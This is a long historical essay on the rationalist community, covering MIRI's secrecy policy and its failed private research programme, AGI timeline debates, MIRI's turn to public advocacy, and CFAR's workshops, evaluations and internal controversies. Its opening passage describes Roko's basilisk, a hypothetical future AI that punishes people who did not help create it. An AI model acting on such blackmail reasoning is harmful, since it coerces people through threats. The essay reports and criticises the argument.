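The community's best-known case of suppressed information is Roko's basilisk, the argument about a punishing AI that Yudkowsky deleted from LessWrong in July 2010. Roko built it on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's account of how an ideal agent should choose. In that theory, two agents who understand each other's reasoning can cooperate without communicating, and Roko extended the idea across time. He argued that if people today can predict that a future AI will punish those who knew of it and did not help, the prediction may frighten them into helping, which gives the AI a reason to be the kind that punishes. Yudkowsky thought the argument was wrong because an AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing people for the past, and because nobody knows a future AI's reasoning well enough for the blackmail to work.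 He still banned the topic for five years, because Roko had mentioned someone who had nightmares about it and because a better version of the argument might be sound. The ban also kept people from explaining on LessWrong why the argument failed.

From 2017 MIRI kept much of its own research private for a different reason. It wanted to keep useful ideas away from people who might build AGI. Outsiders were again in much the same position, because only people who had seen the material could say whether it was dangerous.

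### Shorter timelines in 2017

In April 2017 MIRI's senior staff announced that they now thought an early arrival of AGI more likely. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gives several reasons. AI research was attracting more money and talent, leading companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI openly aimed at AGI, and such groups were starting to look profitable. DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo, had also gone within months from being unable to beat the weakest professionals to dominating the best. MIRI was impressed that AlphaGo had needed no large new idea and that existing techniques, given enough computing power, had met "surprisingly few obstacles".

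The staff disagreed about when AGI would arrive, and they published no percentages. Collectively, they still thought it fairly likely that nobody would build AGI by 2035, but on average they gave an arrival before then "moderately higher probability" than they had a year or two earlier.

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argues against waiting for a clearer signal. He cites an experiment in which students responded to signs of a fire 75% of the time when alone, but tended to hold back in company for fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm helps by making it socially safe to react, and Yudkowsky expected no event to do the same for AGI.

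MIRI became more careful about publishing because its AGI timelines had shortened. If less time remained, a discovery that sped up AGI would take away a larger share of the time left for safety research. MIRI therefore planned to keep a new set of exploratory projects private until at least late 2017, and to review them that autumn. According to MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018), it also ran "a large number of internal research retreats" during the year.

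Secrecy was also part of MIRI's account of how humanity might survive. In a fundraising appeal that December, MIRI (2017) worked backwards from a good future, arguing that humanity would need a stable period in which to decide what it wanted, and before that a technology that could end the immediate danger. MIRI expected this technology to come from a deliberately limited AGI, built by a careful project with a lead over its rivals. Such a project would need, among other things, "strong opsec" (good security practices) and "research closure" (the ability to keep its results to itself). MIRI knew of no project that met all its conditions.

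### The case for not publishing

Soares announced in *2018 Update* (November 2018) that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

In its new research, MIRI looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the method by which nearly all modern AI systems learn. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers inside a neural network in many small steps, each slightly reducing the network's errors. It works well, but engineers can't easily read the reasoning of the systems it produces. MIRI hoped to find a method that was just as broadly useful and people could understand from the start. Its staff wrote experimental software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, to test their intuitions.

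Soares called the aim "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. His example was infinity. Even the best mathematicians of 1700 were muddled about it, but a student today can learn to think about it clearly because later mathematicians worked out better concepts. Soares thought people were just as muddled about what it means to aim an intelligent system at a goal.

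A leak would therefore mainly reveal concepts, and Soares used two comparisons to explain why a concept might be dangerous. The first is interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. For example, if a number lies between 4 and 9, its square root lies between 2 and 3. This guarantees that errors stay within known limits, but it doesn't make computers any faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like that, it should publish them as widely as possible. The second comparison is probability theory. It cannot recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, which can. A discovery of this sort might, years later, help someone build a more powerful AI with no safety benefit. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind of discovery MIRI had made, so he favoured long delays.

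He also argued that the duty to publish was hampering the thinking of MIRI's researchers. They knew that an idea about safety might also be an idea about building AGI, and many would "flinch away" from ideas whose consequences they had not checked. Researchers reported that they thought more freely and took their brainstorming further at retreats where everyone understood that nothing would leave the room. Under the new policy, a researcher could share an idea with colleagues first, and MIRI could consider its dangers when someone wanted to publish it.

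Soares did not think the outside world would miss much in the meantime. He compared MIRI's ideas to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which ran to hundreds of pages. Most scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell had reduced those notes to a few equations. Soares said that readers often misunderstood MIRI's papers, and that machine learning researchers had no practical use for results such as logical induction. Because publication could not be undone, keeping a result private also left MIRI free to publish it later.

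Soares acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit, to get feedback from other scientists and to show donors that its work deserved support. He expected MIRI to suffer most of these disadvantages "in full". Recruitment was already slow, and he was now asking engineers to join a project whose technical content he would not describe. MIRI had set out to hire ten research staff over 2018 and 2019, and late in 2018 it reported that it had added two.

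Soares also said he was explaining his decision, not offering an argument to persuade any rational person in his place. That was honest, but it left readers with little to test. The evidence that working in private helps comes from the researchers' own impressions, including his, of how freely they were thinking. Those impressions don't show that they had better ideas. The argument about leaks is also hard to reconcile with short timelines. Soares conceded that if deep learning was already close to AGI, a new theory from MIRI would probably not have time to influence how people built it. The danger of publishing therefore depended on long timelines, even though short timelines were what made the research urgent. He answered that MIRI did not know which it faced and wanted a policy that was safe in both cases.

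### What outsiders lost

LessWrong users discussed the policy in the comments on Rob Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), which linked to the announcement. The first replies were mostly sympathetic. Ben Pace, a regular writer on the site, thought secrecy was a very bad strategy for building a field but a sensible one for a group that cared only about making progress. David Manheim reported a similar problem in biosecurity, where experts avoid describing the attacks they want to prevent. He said that having to separate what one thinks from what one discusses "imposes a real cost".

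Others pointed to people the policy would hurt. A doctoral student who posted as TurnTrout expected it would be frustrating to spend a dissertation rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Donald Hobson worried about people who might join MIRI in five years and who learn the subject by reading its work. He thought rough notes would be enough for a dedicated reader. John Maxwell argued that several groups working on AI safety are less likely to overlook the same fatal flaw, provided that they can see and correct one another's work. He cited an account of NASA giving the same specification to three independent teams and having their finished programs vote on each decision, because the teams are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

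Maxwell's point bears most directly on the community's own standards. The Sequences warn that people are bad at noticing their own errors, and MIRI's private programme kept its work from most of the outsiders who might have noticed them. Secrecy could also make failure harder to see. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had papers to check in 2016, but a donor who hears that private research is going well has none.

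Secrecy also changes how people argue. Suppose one researcher thinks AGI is near because two existing techniques would fit together well, and another thinks it is far off. The second researcher can publish every reason, but the first may feel unable to, because naming the techniques could lead someone to combine them. Readers then see only the argument that AGI is far off, and anyone who asks for the opposing argument seems to be asking for dangerous information.

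### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher until 2017 who later described its secrecy from the inside, made the best-known version of this complaint. Her July 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam* starts with an unnamed AI organisation that expected AGI soon and kept many of its reasons secret in case they helped someone build it. A colleague of hers called this "a really good lie" because nobody could disprove it.

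Taylor argued that there were strong pressures to predict AGI too early. Bold predictions and fear of rivals both attract money. The Human Brain Project's founder promised in 2009 to simulate a human brain within ten years, and the project received 1.3 billion euros from the European Union, but it was widely considered a failure by 2013. During the Cold War, the US Air Force used an imaginary Soviet missile lead to justify building more missiles. Taylor saw a similar pattern in people who said that they must build AGI first, and discuss strategy in private, because others would be careless. She added that the AI field had a history of shunning its critics, from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in the 1960s to the psychologist Gary Marcus.

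Scott Alexander objected to the word "scam" because it suggests deliberate fraud, while much of the essay described sincere people with biased reasoning. He also thought one could write an equally persuasive essay about bias towards long timelines. Another commenter supported this point, saying that long timelines were the respectable view among AI researchers, who remembered earlier funding collapses and feared that hype would cause another. Taylor agreed that such pressures existed but thought she had picked an important distortion to write about. Zachary Lipton, one of the professors she had quoted, told her she had left out context, and she apologised and added a note.

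A LessWrong administrator who worked at MIRI, writing in a personal capacity, defended some secrecy. They argued that in the years before the atomic bomb, a physicist with a private reason to think it would work had good grounds for keeping quiet. But they agreed that nobody should be able to "hijack the group epistemology" by declaring a subject too dangerous to discuss. Another reply suggested a compromise in which forecasters would publish the probabilities they gave to different dates and say roughly how much of their reasoning they were withholding, without revealing the technical details. This would have answered much of Taylor's complaint at little risk. MIRI had done only part of this in 2017, when it listed some of its reasons but gave no figures.

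Taylor offered little technical argument of her own, and said that she would have written a different essay, or none, if she had found the technical case for early AGI convincing. A commenter who looked at a preliminary model behind her view found that it rested largely on one guess, a 99% probability that the number of lifetimes of experience needed to train a human-level AI would be more than 10,000 times the number of Go games needed to train AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. The commenter would have put the probability at about 50%. Taylor answered that acting strategically in the real world for a month was far harder to learn than a single game of Go.

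### How the timelines have turned out

The 2019 sceptics' views on AI progress have held up less well than those of the people they criticised. As of December 2026, AI systems often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. This progress came mainly from larger and better-trained neural networks, as MIRI had suggested it might in its remark about AlphaGo. One participant in the discussion of Taylor's essay admitted six years later to having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical impact, and said that the people promoting AI had been right about the direction, whatever their incentives.

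Careful forecasts with later dates have also aged badly. Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing power AGI would need, and gave a median date of 2053. Tom Davidson's 2023 update, which allowed for AI helping to improve itself, moved the date to 2043. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander writes that even 2043 "now feels on the late side". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, observes that people once argued over whether AGI might come within a couple of decades at all, and that timelines now considered long would have counted as short in that debate.

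This does not yet prove MIRI right about 2035, which is more than eight years away. MIRI's forecast would also be hard to score, because "medium-to-high probability" is not a number. If one forecaster had given AGI by 2035 a 50% chance and another 20%, its arrival by then would multiply the odds in favour of the first by 2.5. Yudkowsky later made a bolder forecast, writing in December 2022 that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance of their child living to see kindergarten". A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* took this to imply a median date of about September 2028 for AI killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that it is better to say "I don't know" than "a bunch of wrong stuff".

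Taylor may still have been right that money and rivalry encourage people to exaggerate. But she inferred too much from that about when AGI would come, since other incentives pushed the other way and none of them determined how well neural networks would work. Her complaint about secret reasons does not depend on who was right about when AGI would come, because outsiders have no good reason to believe a forecast that nobody can check when it is made, even if it turns out to be correct.

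### What came of the research

Before the formal policy existed, MIRI already expected its public output to fall. In spring 2017, Soares forecast MIRI's public progress for that year on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). MIRI published his forecast beside its own scores for the two previous years.

| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | Forecast for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about logic, and learning by an agent that is part of its world | 5 | 5 | 2 |
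| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trusting a successor smarter than oneself | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Tolerating the designers' errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Specifying the right values | 1 | 2 | 1 |

MIRI gave these ratings to its own work, and Open Philanthropy's reviewers were less favourable about its work in 2015 and 2016. But MIRI published its earlier predictions, some of which had been too optimistic and others too pessimistic, so readers could see how well it understood its progress. Readers had no comparable way to follow the private programme.

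The table also bears on a charge by Benjamin Hoffman, a long-standing critic of the community's institutions. In *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?* (2025), he says that Taylor was responsible for much of MIRI's published research in the 2010s and that MIRI "largely stopped publishing once she left". However, Taylor still worked there when Soares predicted the decline, which he attributed partly to how MIRI was using its researchers' time. MIRI also continued to publish some research. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant presented Cartesian frames, a new mathematical model of agents, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses considered. Evan Hubinger compared eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. MIRI warned that this public work was not typical of its research as a whole, most of which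 remained private.

In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" in its private research programme but disappointing concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. It had been moving too slowly for the time they thought was left. MIRI spent slightly over $7.4 million in 2020, more than four times what it had spent in 2016, though part of the increase paid for moving staff during the pandemic. Some researchers left, some tried to rescue the work and others looked for something new.

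MIRI was more open about this failure than critics of secrecy might have expected. It announced the result within about two years of introducing the policy, and it held no formal fundraiser that winter because it wanted firmer plans before appealing to donors. But Open Philanthropy had awarded its largest grant to MIRI only eight months before the announcement, and outsiders had no independent way to anticipate the failure.

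They also had no way to learn from it. Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. If MIRI had carried out a good idea badly, another team could try again, but if the theory was wrong, others should avoid it. The statement contained no technical account from which others could decide. In a later online discussion, a MIRI employee, speaking personally, defended a failed research push as "absolutely the right bet" although it had produced "(essentially) nothing". The employee dated the push to 2020 and 2021, so it may have been the last phase of the same programme or a successor to it.

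No one can say whether the research would have gone better in public. Finding a replacement for gradient descent was a very ambitious goal, and open projects of that kind usually fail too. The benefits of secrecy look small in hindsight, because a failed programme probably had little to leak and AI advanced quickly without MIRI's work. MIRI could not have known this in 2018, but the drawbacks that Soares listed were already close to certain and the danger was speculative.

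### "Death with Dignity" and the turn to the public

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". The date let readers treat the post as a joke, but most understood that he was serious about the substance. He wrote that humanity would not solve the problem of making advanced AI safe, and that people should therefore try to improve very poor odds instead of acting as though success were likely. He measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so doubling a tiny chance counted as one unit of dignity, however small the chance remained. He also warned against using despair as an excuse for desperate or unethical plans.

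MIRI became more open at about the same time. In 2022 its staff released a draft Yudkowsky had written in 2017 about how to run an AGI project, and explained that they now wanted to share much more of their thinking. They had become less sure which path was best, and thought more candid conversations in the wider community would improve humanity's chances. In 2018 they had wanted to keep half-formed ideas to themselves so that a small group could make progress faster.

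By January 2024 MIRI had made policy and communications its top priority. In *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*, Harlan (2024) explained that MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving the technical problem in time and relatively more hopeful about persuading people. MIRI called for an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than people, and continued to support some technical research. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Soares, whose 2018 announcement had insisted that MIRI's work was not outreach, was by then one of its main public advocates.

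### Did anyone hold an inquiry?

Hoffman thinks that this change should have prompted self-examination but did not. He wrote in July 2025 that "Death with Dignity" should have been a "halt, melt, catch fire moment", the community's expression for stopping everything because a basic belief has turned out to be wrong. In his view, the post and the rise of OpenAI showed that the political strategy behind AI safety had failed. He had expected "a lot of open-minded postmortem discussion, not just a pivot".

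Commenters in the same thread disagreed about what Yudkowsky had intended. One thought he had clearly meant to provoke the reaction Hoffman wanted. Another found this a strange purpose for MIRI's founder, who had long favoured secrecy. A third had reacted much as Hoffman hoped, losing faith that MIRI had a plan and accepting personal responsibility for the problem.

Others described rethinking that had happened in private. One person had reconsidered after the post but couldn't remember why they had said so little about it publicly. They recalled that a CFAR postmortem had prompted much discussion in person, but didn't recall anyone writing it up. They also thought MIRI had visibly changed, getting along with AI companies and effective altruists before 2022 and openly criticising them afterwards. Hoffman replied that this was not enough unless MIRI had also investigated why the friendlier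 approach had once seemed wise. The person assumed it had, and cared more about whether the new approach worked than whether MIRI had published its reasoning.

Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had spent many hundreds of hours, perhaps over a thousand, analysing the community's failures or calling for others to do so. Most of the results were in scattered comments, and the one full post he named was about why some rationalists and effective altruists "turn crazy". Hoffman answered that this was a different subject from institutional corruption. Another participant said they still did not know which failures Hoffman wanted people to examine, which was a fair complaint about a post that covered three controversies in a few paragraphs.

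Hoffman was largely right that no public inquiry took place. Nobody in the thread pointed to one. Ben Pace thought it natural to ask what had gone wrong after about ten years of failure, and said he had considered organising a public retrospective himself. But Hoffman overstated the silence. MIRI had admitted the failure of its main research programme more than a year before "Death with Dignity", and it later explained its change of strategy. His accusation that people had answered the crisis with "transparent derailing" also fits this thread poorly, since several of the people who replied agreed with part of his criticism. These people had mostly done their rethinking in private, so donors, newcomers and researchers elsewhere could not correct their conclusions or learn from them.

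## The Center for Applied Rationality and its turn to AI risk

CFAR took on the work of figuring out how to teach good reasoning and checking that the teaching worked, which the Sequences had not done. Its founders first hoped to reach hundreds of thousands of people through clubs and schools. Yudkowsky tried to write a lesson on sunk costs (money or effort already spent, which people wrongly let influence what they do next) that a beginner could read aloud to a local group. By the first workshops in 2012, the founders had mostly given up on the general public and chosen to teach smaller groups.

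### What a workshop taught

*Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* advertised three short events between May and July 2012, with more practice and exercises than the Sequences. Newcomers could expect to follow the material if they had read at least fifteen of Yudkowsky's main posts. The standard workshop soon became four days long, usually at a venue away from other groups. In the mid-2010s a place cost about $3,900, and one participant called this by far the biggest expense of their life until then.

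CFAR held about 60 workshops between 2012 and early 2020, with a staff of no more than ten or eleven. One early instructor told people that she taught "defensive driving for your brain". People who attended in 2014 and early 2015 were 27 years old on average. They wanted to do well in graduate school or at work, improve their relationships or speak better in public, and they practised the techniques on problems like these.

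One of the techniques, goal factoring, helps a person find the separate purposes behind something they do. Suppose Maria spends two evenings a week at a Spanish class she doesn't enjoy.

1. She lists everything the class is for. She wants to talk to her in-laws, meet people and get out of the house.
2. She takes each purpose separately and thinks of other ways to achieve it. She could practise with her in-laws by phone and join a running club.
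3. She imagines dropping the class and doing these things instead.
4. If that feels like a relief, she switches. If something still feels wrong, she looks for a purpose missing from her list. She may find that she needs a teacher who notices when she has done no work.

Double crux is a technique in which two people who disagree look for a crux they share. A crux is a belief that would change someone's mind about the main question if it turned out to be false. For example, if Ana thinks a school should start an hour later and Ben thinks it shouldn't, each asks what would change their own mind. Ana would give up her view if pupils went to bed an hour later, and Ben would give up his if they slept longer. Both opinions therefore depend on whether a later start gives pupils more sleep, and the two can look for schools that have tried it. This can help them avoid arguing about things that would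 change neither mind, such as bus timetables. If the conversation becomes heated, they can list beliefs that both will keep whoever is right, such as that tired pupils learn badly. CFAR called such a belief an "anti-crux".

### Whether the training helped

Scott Alexander had doubted the value of such training before CFAR existed. In an April 2009 LessWrong post, "Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great", he distinguished the good sense of any intelligent, scientifically literate person from what people gain by studying material like the Sequences. He thought this study had made his own thinking clearer, but he could name hardly any practical benefit, and he saw little sign that successful people had done it. He also suspected that people's main obstacle is failing to do what they already know they should, a problem that a better theory of evidence does not solve.

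CFAR tried to test its teaching from the beginning. In the summer of 2012 it randomly admitted 15 applicants and kept 17 others as a control group. In its first summary for supporters, CFAR reported that income, happiness and exercise had not visibly risen a year later. It called this "non-negligible evidence of absence", although a trial this small could detect only large effects. CFAR later reported that the workshops had improved emotional stability and self-efficacy (people's confidence that they can deal with problems). But a trial that measures many things will often show a few differences by chance, and CFAR had said that most of its results were negative.

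CFAR was also slow to publish results. A critic advised people not to donate until it produced the randomised trials it talked about, and CFAR conceded that a page on its website was out of date and made a claim it shouldn't have made. At the end of 2015, a member of the 2012 control group complained that the results had still not appeared. CFAR replied that its staff had thought the results uninformative, and that not writing them up had been a mistake.

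CFAR's larger study had no control group because staff did not want to make people who were eager to attend wait a year. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Dan Keys compared participants' survey answers from about a week before a workshop with their answers about a year later. Of the 196 people CFAR asked to complete both surveys, 135 did. Keys reported the changes as effect sizes (d), meaning the average change divided by the spread of people's scores before the workshop. With a d of 0.3, an average participant would move to about the 62nd percentile of the original group.

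| Measure | Effect size (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Using effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Finding emotions a help in pursuing goals | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work, school or career | 0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of acquiring useful techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
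| Self-efficacy | 0.16 | Yes |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Conversations about biases, faults and strategies | 0.02 | No |
| Hours worked | -0.10 | No |

Keys discussed the study's weaknesses at length and had reasonable answers to some of them. People in their twenties become more conscientious with age, but only by about 0.03 a year. If participants had been improving anyway, those who waited longer before the second survey should have improved more, but they had not. Missing answers did not seem to matter much either. When CFAR followed up with people from the last two workshops until 88% had replied, their average improvement matched that of the whole sample. It is harder to rule out that people sign up when life is going unusually badly and would have recovered without help. Keys pointed out that many booked months ahead, which gave them time to recover before the first survey.

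The reliance on self-report is more damaging. Workshops taught people to plan for obstacles and to treat emotions as useful, so participants may have learned which answers sound good. Keys advised readers to put less trust in the answers on those two topics, which contributed to the two largest effects in the study. Income and hours worked, which are harder to misjudge in one's own favour, did not change. CFAR was also surveying two friends of each participant, which is a better check than self-report.

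Keys included a few tests of reasoning. In one puzzle, Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Participants had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married then she is looking at George, and if she isn't then Jack is looking at her. Of the half of participants who saw the puzzle before their workshop, 34% got it right, compared with 43% of the half who saw it afterwards. With so few people, that gap could easily be due to chance. The tests of three other biases were too weak to detect any bias in the first place.

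The biggest gap concerns epistemic rationality, the skill that the founders thought AI safety needed. In 2012 CFAR interviewed applicants about intellectual topics and scored how well they reasoned, but it dropped the measure because the scoring proved unreliable. The 2015 study did not focus on the accuracy of people's beliefs, so neither study showed that a workshop made anyone's beliefs more accurate.

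Alexander's argument is fairly consistent with this evidence. Participants said they were happier and better organised, which he might not have predicted, but the study found no change in their earnings. A year is a short time to expect a raise, and some people describe much larger benefits. One wrote that CFAR had permanently increased their sense of agency, but that they would be surprised if this had happened to most participants. The debate has continued on LessWrong, where a June 2026 post was titled "Extreme Rationality: Still Not That Great".

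### The change of mission in 2016

CFAR had long called itself "cause-neutral", meaning it taught people to think and left them to choose what to work on. On 3 December 2016 it announced that it would now work for the sake of AI safety. Salamon (2016), in *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*, explained that CFAR needed a clear mission and that its staff cared a great deal about humanity's survival. She argued that AI safety lacked good collective thinking more than it lacked supporters, because making AI safe was a research problem and nobody yet had "copyable opinions that will get us there". CFAR would therefore concentrate on AI researchers, effective altruists and people interested in how thinking works.

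Salamon promised that CFAR would teach these people general skills and would not push its own opinions about AI. She called this "Brier boosting", after the Brier score, which measures how far probability forecasts are from what happened. A lower score is better, so, as one reader pointed out, boosting it would mean worse forecasts.

Salamon wrote that CFAR had already been working backwards from AI risk to some extent before the announcement. Another commenter said that it had long sought out people who might solve the world's problems but had not publicised this well. CFAR would continue its public workshops, partly because an independent community was good for the art of rationality and partly because it needed the fees. Two weeks later, in the discussion under Zolayvar (2016), *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, Salamon described the aim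 as "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk". She admitted that she had not yet found a clear way to say what she meant.

Critics objected that an organisation that teaches reasoning should not commit itself to a conclusion. One donor expected to stop giving because they thought CFAR's staff would be tempted to discover and promote only the methods that led people to worry about AI. In the comments on *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*, a reader who agreed that AI safety was important still feared "even stronger pressure to accept community consensus". This reader would have preferred a separate organisation for AI, as Open Philanthropy had split off from GiveWell. Someone who had enjoyed that May's workshop said they had gone partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, or at least appeared to be.

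Salamon later supplied the best evidence that they were right. In *Comment reply* (2022), her retrospective on CFAR, she describes internal double crux, a technique she had developed in which a person holds the conversation with themselves. She ran many people through a 90-minute version about AI risk. Participants asked themselves whether the danger was real, and whether words such as "AI" referred to anything definite, until their gut expectations and abstract reasoning agreed. Salamon had modelled this on how mathematicians read a textbook, accepting that a proof is sound and then questioning it until they can see why the theorem has to be true.

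She meant the exercise to improve people's thinking, but she gave it a prominent place in CFAR's AI programmes largely because it often persuaded people to take AI risk seriously. In hindsight she thought it had often let the verbal part of the mind override the rest, even when the verbal part was wrong. Her example is "Bob", who had burnt out working on AI safety. After a session with her he was no longer very worried and returned to the work, but burnt out again about a year later.

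Salamon calls her account guesswork, and a few remembered cases can't show how often the exercise misled people. Still, she had no obvious reason to invent a story so unflattering to herself. Her account also shows why good intentions were not enough to keep the 2016 promise. Staff could see within an afternoon whether an exercise had made someone care about AI, but it took years to find out whether it had made them a better researcher.

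### Recruiting for MIRI

CFAR found people for MIRI mainly through two programmes the organisations ran together. The MIRI Summer Fellows programme brought mathematicians and programmers together to work on the kind of problem MIRI studied. CFAR's *May Newsletter* announced that the programme would run again in August 2019 in Bodega Bay, California. The other programme, a series of AI workshops for computer scientists, ran until 2020. MIRI paid the workshops' direct costs and lent researchers to them because it needed staff for its new private research.

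People close to CFAR have disagreed about how much of its work was recruitment for MIRI. In October 2021 a LessWrong commenter guessed that CFAR was "about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI and only 40% something else". Salamon replied that this had been true for the last few years but no longer was. Another participant with inside knowledge said that from 2015 to 2018 most of CFAR's effort had gone elsewhere, although its staff looked out for promising people at ordinary workshops. The same participant said that the workshops for computer scientists began as a more or less independent project and became one of the two or three most important things CFAR did.

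The accounts mostly cover different years, so they conflict less than they seem to. Recruiting for MIRI was probably a sideline for CFAR until 2018 and one of its main activities from then until the pandemic. The 60% figure is a commenter's guess that Salamon accepted, and she gave no figures for staff time or spending. The arrangement lapsed when MIRI gave up the research it had been hiring for.

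Salamon could not describe MIRI's private research to these recruits, so she tried to make the workshops impressive enough for participants to judge MIRI by the quality of its friends' thinking. In *Comment reply*, she recalls that she avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks. She often kept opinions to herself when they might look foolish, or when they went against "the MIRI orthodoxy" and seemed likely to be wrong. She also chose classes partly for how competent they would make the organisers look. She told herself that she was giving people true evidence, but she had started from the wish that they would trust her and MIRI. The salesman in Yudkowsky's example of the two boxes reasons the same way. Salamon thought such minor deceptions were fairly normal, but believed they had made honest conversation harder for participants and staff.

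### Debugging between managers and staff

In October 2021 Jessica Taylor published an essay comparing MIRI and CFAR with Leverage Research, another Bay Area group. An anonymous commenter, PhoenixFriend, responded by alleging that junior staff at CFAR could hardly avoid debugging sessions with Salamon and other leaders, who could avoid being debugged themselves. PhoenixFriend also alleged that Salamon sometimes described her method as "implanting an engine of desperation" in people.

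A staff member who had worked at CFAR from 2016 to 2020 called the claim about debugging false, or at least far too general. They said they could easily refuse a session, had asked for most of the ones they had, and had a deep conversation of this kind with Salamon about once every four months. They had occasionally debugged her. They described debugging as asking questions to help someone understand a problem, without trying to change them. They had never heard the phrase "engine of desperation", though Salamon had for a time been interested in "quiet desperation" as a state to work from. They also objected to describing such a small organisation as having leaders and a "rank and file", because whoever ran a project directed the others. At least one other person endorsed this reply.

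The same staff member conceded that early on they had been too willing to defer to Salamon, and might make big changes in their direction at her suggestion without really understanding why. They did not think this had done them much harm, and considered it common among young people who admire someone. They also knew of colleagues whose sessions with her seemed "somewhat more fraught", but thought PhoenixFriend had described those badly too.

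In the same discussion, Salamon wrote that as a leader she had been "manipulating the staff of CFAR by giving them narratives" about how their work would help save the world. She told different people different stories and adjusted them according to the response. She said she had not told anyone anything she believed false, but had held back information to keep control of CFAR's plans. She was willing to call this corruption, in the sense of abusing discretion entrusted to her. At a board member's request she added that nobody had embezzled money, and she guessed that close observers would rank CFAR among the less corrupt half of comparable charities.

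PhoenixFriend's claim that debugging was almost compulsory has little support beyond PhoenixFriend's own word, and a named colleague's experience contradicts it. The evidence that Salamon had great influence over her staff is much stronger, since both she and a colleague who defended CFAR describe it. An employee who is free to refuse every session can still find it hard to disagree with a manager who knows their doubts and tells them what the world needs. In *Comment reply*, Salamon describes how this can go wrong when a group believes that certain people can fix psychological "bugs" and that whatever gets in the way of the cause is probably a bug. Those with power over someone's job then also gain power over the person's mind.

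### Why CFAR fell short

In November 2019, protesters at a CFAR retreat accused the organisation in their flyers of developing hardly any new techniques. Salamon, who was less critical, thought the workshops had helped many people and introduced them to friends and collaborators, but that CFAR had made less progress than one might have hoped towards an art of rationality that helps with hard problems such as AI risk.

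She thought the main cause was a lack of contact with reality. Staff kept a class if they found it convincing, students liked it and seemed changed by it, and staff approved of the change. They did not check often enough whether it helped anyone make lasting progress on a problem outside the classroom. Such checks are slow and unpredictable, and an instructor who skips them can produce more exciting classes in the meantime. Yudkowsky had foreseen the danger and proposed that teachers of rationality should need real accomplishments in another field, and that nobody should respect them more for their teaching than for those accomplishments.

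Students' own goals did not provide the missing test either, though Salamon had hoped they would. She came to think that in many fields the quickest way to feel successful is to persuade other people or oneself. Writing a program that runs is a good test of reasoning, and a better one than getting a reputation as a good programmer. She also thought it dangerous to change how one's mind works based on a theory, because one then has to use the altered mind to judge whether the change was a mistake.

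A sympathetic commenter gave an example of how such changes can backfire. Most people underestimate how long their projects will take and give too little weight to distant rewards. These errors partly cancel, since someone who would be put off by a distant reward may still start a worthwhile project if they wrongly expect to finish it soon. If a workshop teaches them only to plan accurately, they may never start. The commenter thought CFAR's workshops had been fairly well balanced in this respect and that CFAR had got "quite far", but worried more about other groups borrowing single classes.

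CFAR's focus on running events may also explain why its teaching changed so little in response to evidence, and this explanation requires no theory about anyone's motives. An employee who worked there full-time from 2014 to 2016 recalled that staff spent most of their time planning and running events. Colleagues believed they would have time to develop the curriculum systematically once the logistics improved, but when the logistics did improve, CFAR ran more events. Another former employee stressed that the task was hard, since there may have been few suitable people to find and the training might take ten years to show results. That may be true, but the same argument could excuse almost any failure.

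Salamon wrote her retrospective without consulting most of the people who had worked with her, and mostly confined it to her own part. CFAR also held a postmortem weekend, but apparently nobody published its findings, and there was a dispute over the guest list. In the comments on *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?*, Hoffman says an attendee told him he wasn't invited because he was "not a STEM person", although he has a master's degree in mathematics and statistics. Someone who attended guessed it was because he had never worked at CFAR. Hoffman replied that he had taught at one workshop as a guest, and that some invitees had never worked there.

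### Workshops since the pandemic

CFAR did little public work during the pandemic. It moved towards hourly pay and began lending its venue, money and contacts to staff and trained instructors for their own projects. Salamon said it was also taking more care not to let anyone speak for the others or organise them around a single story. In autumn 2022 it ran four experimental workshops in the Czech Republic, then held no standard workshops for three years.

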